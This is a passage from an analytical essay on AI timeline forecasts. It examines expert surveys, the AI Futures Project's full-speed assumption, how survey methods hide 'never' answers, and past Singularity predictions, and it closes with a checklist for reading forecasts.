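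A median also hides disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Even people who predict similar outcomes may have opposite reasons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists attributed the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues greatly without adding staff. A slump in investment would be a large social obstacle in the first group's forecasts, but it would surprise the second group.

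### Forecasts at full speed

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its future forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this before. Its supplementary notes had implied an allowance for non-technical delays, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. That makes the group's older dates hard to interpret. For example, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for strong AGI were five years apart in November 2025, and part of that gap may have come from different assumptions about government action.

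The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up those engineers today. Kokotajlo estimates that they work about twice as fast with AI as without it. He thinks the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, it would arrive in the spring of 2030.

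Some social obstacles remain in this calculation even though the group assumes full speed. If engineers already wait for colleagues to review their code, the wait lowers the measured speed-up. Another of the group's methods extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which depends on how quickly customers buy. The assumption excludes any new obstacle, such as a ban, that would make progress slower than is technically possible.

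To turn such a forecast into one about the actual world, we need the probability of a slowdown and its likely effect. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, gives a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of a serious slowdown, which would reduce these figures to 20 and 70 per cent. The overall probabilities are then:

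- by 2030: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 per cent
- by 2035: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76 per cent

In this example the slowdown takes 16 percentage points off the forecast for 2030 but only 4 off the one for 2035.

The group thinks a full-speed forecast is more informative than one that includes a guess about restraint. That is reasonable for a group that also proposes restraint, because anyone judging such a plan needs to know what would happen without it. In July and August 2026 it posted *AI 2040: Plan A* and a set of proposals for regulating American developers. But a forecast that assumes full speed is hard to refute. OpenAI had stopped part of its training that summer, so the assumption was already slightly false. If there is no Automated Coder in 2035, the forecasters will have to show that the pauses were long enough to explain it.

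Other forecasters leave obstacles out less openly, by extending a trend. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a model by Epoch AI that gave transformative AI a 70 per cent chance by 2050, with a median of 2036. Its default inputs extrapolated historical trends and did not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff. A trend includes the effects of past obstacles, so extending it means assuming that regulators and electricity suppliers will slow progress about as much as before.

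The estimate that put transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 per cent, by contrast, includes separate factors for obstacles. Among them are a 46 per cent chance that the world massively expands its production of chips and power, and a 70 per cent chance that regulation doesn't derail the project. Because the factors are separate, readers can see how much each obstacle lowers the estimate and change the numbers they reject. A reader who thinks regulation won't matter can divide the result by 0.7, which still leaves it below 1.5 per cent.

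### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

AI Impacts ran a large survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The published results give very different dates for two milestones that sound like the same achievement. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

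Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest edition. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The table shows the years by which the researchers collectively gave each milestone a 50 per cent chance in the last three editions:

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap |
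|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates, 2042 and 2098, are defined by what machines could do, whether or not employers buy them. The definitions therefore don't support reading the gap between the dates as the researchers' estimate of the delay from social obstacles.

The gap is also odd because an occupation is made up of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks that the different definitions and wording may explain part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as a framing effect, in which people's answers depend on how the question is worded. But that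 review describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard than AI Impacts' own. Under that definition, a later date for full automation would not be surprising.

Social obstacles may still have influenced the answers. A researcher asked about "tasks" may think of writing a program or proving a theorem, whereas one asked about "occupations" may think of a priest, a judge or a nursery teacher, and of the people who would object to a machine in that job. But the gap shrank by almost half between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, much more than the law or public attitudes changed, so expected resistance probably doesn't account for most of it. It seems more likely that people have no stable opinion about when the last occupation will become automatable, and that wording explains most of the gap. AI Impacts could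 test this by asking the same researchers both questions, plus a third about when machines will actually be doing most of the work.

The choice of wording matters a great deal to anyone quoting the survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations. It reanalyses the data that produced the 2047 result and combines the two questions:

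| Question | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The middle date for occupations is 2110 here and 2116 in the previous table because the calculations differ.)

Even the latest answers predate most of the progress in AI agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have since measured. The sample also has gaps. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

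### How "never" drops out of a survey

The year 2843 in the table is partly a product of the mathematics. To get the first two rows, analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each researcher's answers. The total probability under such a curve is always 100 per cent, so the method assumes that the forecast event will eventually happen. If a researcher thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that machines will never do every job, the curve can only represent that view as a date centuries away.

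The way analysts combine the answers can also hide "never". The first two rows average the researchers' probabilities for each year, while the third uses the median researcher. Suppose a quarter of those surveyed are sure that full automation will never happen, and the rest are sure it will happen by 2100. The average probability for 2100 is 75 per cent and can't go any higher in later years, but the median is 100 per cent, which doesn't reflect the doubters at all. This is one reason the 80 per cent date in the third row can be earlier than the dates in both rows above it.

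Some pollsters offer "never" as an answer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an online survey of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Four respondents (about 4 per cent) answered that nobody can achieve AGI, and three (about 3 per cent) that AI systems will never improve themselves recursively. The first answer means that AGI is impossible, while the second means only that recursive self-improvement will never happen, which could also be the result of a permanent ban.

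In the same survey, 22 per cent of respondents thought that AGI already existed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The system did not have to cover every occupation, and there was no limit on its cost. This definition probably explains much of the difference between this result and a median of 2050.

### Forecasting the effects

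To measure social change in its forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their broad effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). On average, experts give AI a 35 per cent chance of matching level 8 by 2040, 24 per cent for level 9 and 11 per cent for level 10.

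On average, the panel gives a combined 35 per cent to levels 9 and 10, which come closest to a Singularity. Its median answers about AGI imply only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a few very high answers can raise an average much more than a median. Still, at least some experts seem to expect AI to transform society before any system meets the institute's strict definition of AGI. If so, a late date for AGI is weaker evidence against an early Singularity than it appears.

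Portfolio also reports the panel's direct forecasts of adoption. The experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, whereas the public's median is 10 per cent. The share in August 2024 was at most 3.5 per cent, so the experts expect at least a fivefold increase in about six years. A worker counts as assisted whether or not her employer has reorganised anything, so even if the 18 per cent forecast proved accurate, we could not infer from it how much employers had reorganised.

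Another approach is to assume a given technology and ask only about its consequences. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) described several hypothetical results in automating AI research to 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, who predicted how much progress would speed up and how society would change in each case. The sample was tiny, but more surveys like this could show whether people who disagree about when the technology will arrive also disagree about its effects.

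### Predictions that came due

Believers in the Singularity have been setting dates for sixty years, and several of those dates have passed. Good's date was the end of the twentieth century. Social obstacles explain little of his error. Governments cut their funding for AI research in the 1970s and 1980s, but mainly because the results had disappointed them. If the number of components on a chip has doubled every two years since 2000, it has grown about 8,000-fold. Still, no machine outdoes every human at every intellectual task. Even unlimited money and public enthusiasm would probably not have produced such a machine with the computers of 2000.

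Vinge wrote in 1993 that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ended in 2023 and the human era has not ended, but the first part of the prediction is harder to judge. If someone eventually builds a superhuman AI with methods and chips that existed in 2023, Vinge could argue that the means arrived on time and people were slow to use them. However, the most obvious social obstacles were absent, since no government had banned the research and companies were competing to invest in it. More likely, researchers didn't yet know how to build one. His other forecast, which runs to 2030, is still open.

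People sometimes cite a third failure, "Singularity 2005", which Eliezer Yudkowsky had on his T-shirts in 1998. Yudkowsky, who later helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in his comment for Hanson's collection that this was "not a prediction; that's a target date", so missing it was the failure of a plan rather than a forecast. His guess was the same as Vinge's, between 2005 and 2030. But he also wrote that he would have given a 5 per cent chance of a Singularity when Douglas Lenat ran EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that could revise some of its own rules. Having thought that one program might be enough, he can hardly blame slow institutions for the years that followed, because he had underestimated the technical problem.

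Good's and Vinge's forecasts were both too early, and in both cases the main reason seems to have been technical. They are poor evidence that society will delay the Singularity, because there was hardly any relevant technology for society to delay.

The record of *AI 2027* is different. In its August update, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI had progressed at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in that scenario. The scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had held up well. Some of the clearest misses concerned people and governments. In the scenario, the Chinese state merges its companies' AI projects and gives them priority for computing power by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The largest error in the group's comparison was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind, though the group now doubts that its measure was a good one. In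 these cases, politicians and the public reacted more slowly than the forecasters expected, but AI research hardly depended on their reaction, so their slowness doesn't explain why AI progressed more slowly than predicted.

### Predictions that were too slow

Recent forecasters have also made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

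The institute's 2026 panel may also turn out to have been too cautious. In late April, the longest software tasks that an AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability on METR's benchmark were those that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. The median expert predicted that this figure would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of an Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, slightly below the median forecast with more than seven months of the year left. The experts had also given even odds that an AI would reach eight hours by 2030. If the figure doubled only once a year after May 2026, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

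Ordinary social obstacles can't explain an error like the one about the Olympiad, because obstacles delay things and this result came earlier than forecast. A mathematics test needs no customers, licences or new factories, and a laboratory can run it as soon as the model is ready. The forecasters could have exaggerated some obstacle, for instance by assuming that no company would spend millions on a school mathematics competition, but the simpler explanation is that they underestimated the technology.

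Such a miss is good evidence that forecasters can underestimate how fast research advances inside a laboratory, but much weaker evidence about events outside it. A forecaster whose predicted date for progress in mathematics was five years too late could still be right that courts will take twenty years to accept a machine's judgement.

Expert surveys don't bear out the familiar complaint that human-level AI is always the same number of years away. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The first AI Impacts survey, the same year, gave 2061, and the latest gives 2042, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 between those two surveys. The samples and questions differ, so we can't read these figures as one continuous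 record, and agreement about a date doesn't make it correct.

### What to check before using a forecast

- The event. Does the forecast concern a machine that somebody could build, one that somebody sells, one that most firms use, or a changed society?
- The date. Which year goes with which probability, and does the forecaster give a separate figure for "ever"? If not, the probability left over after the last date includes both "later" and "never".
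- The conditions. What has to be true for the forecast to apply, such as full-speed development or the absence of war, and how likely is that?
- The obstacles assumed away. Which laws, shortages, investors or customers are missing from the calculation, and how many years could each of them add?
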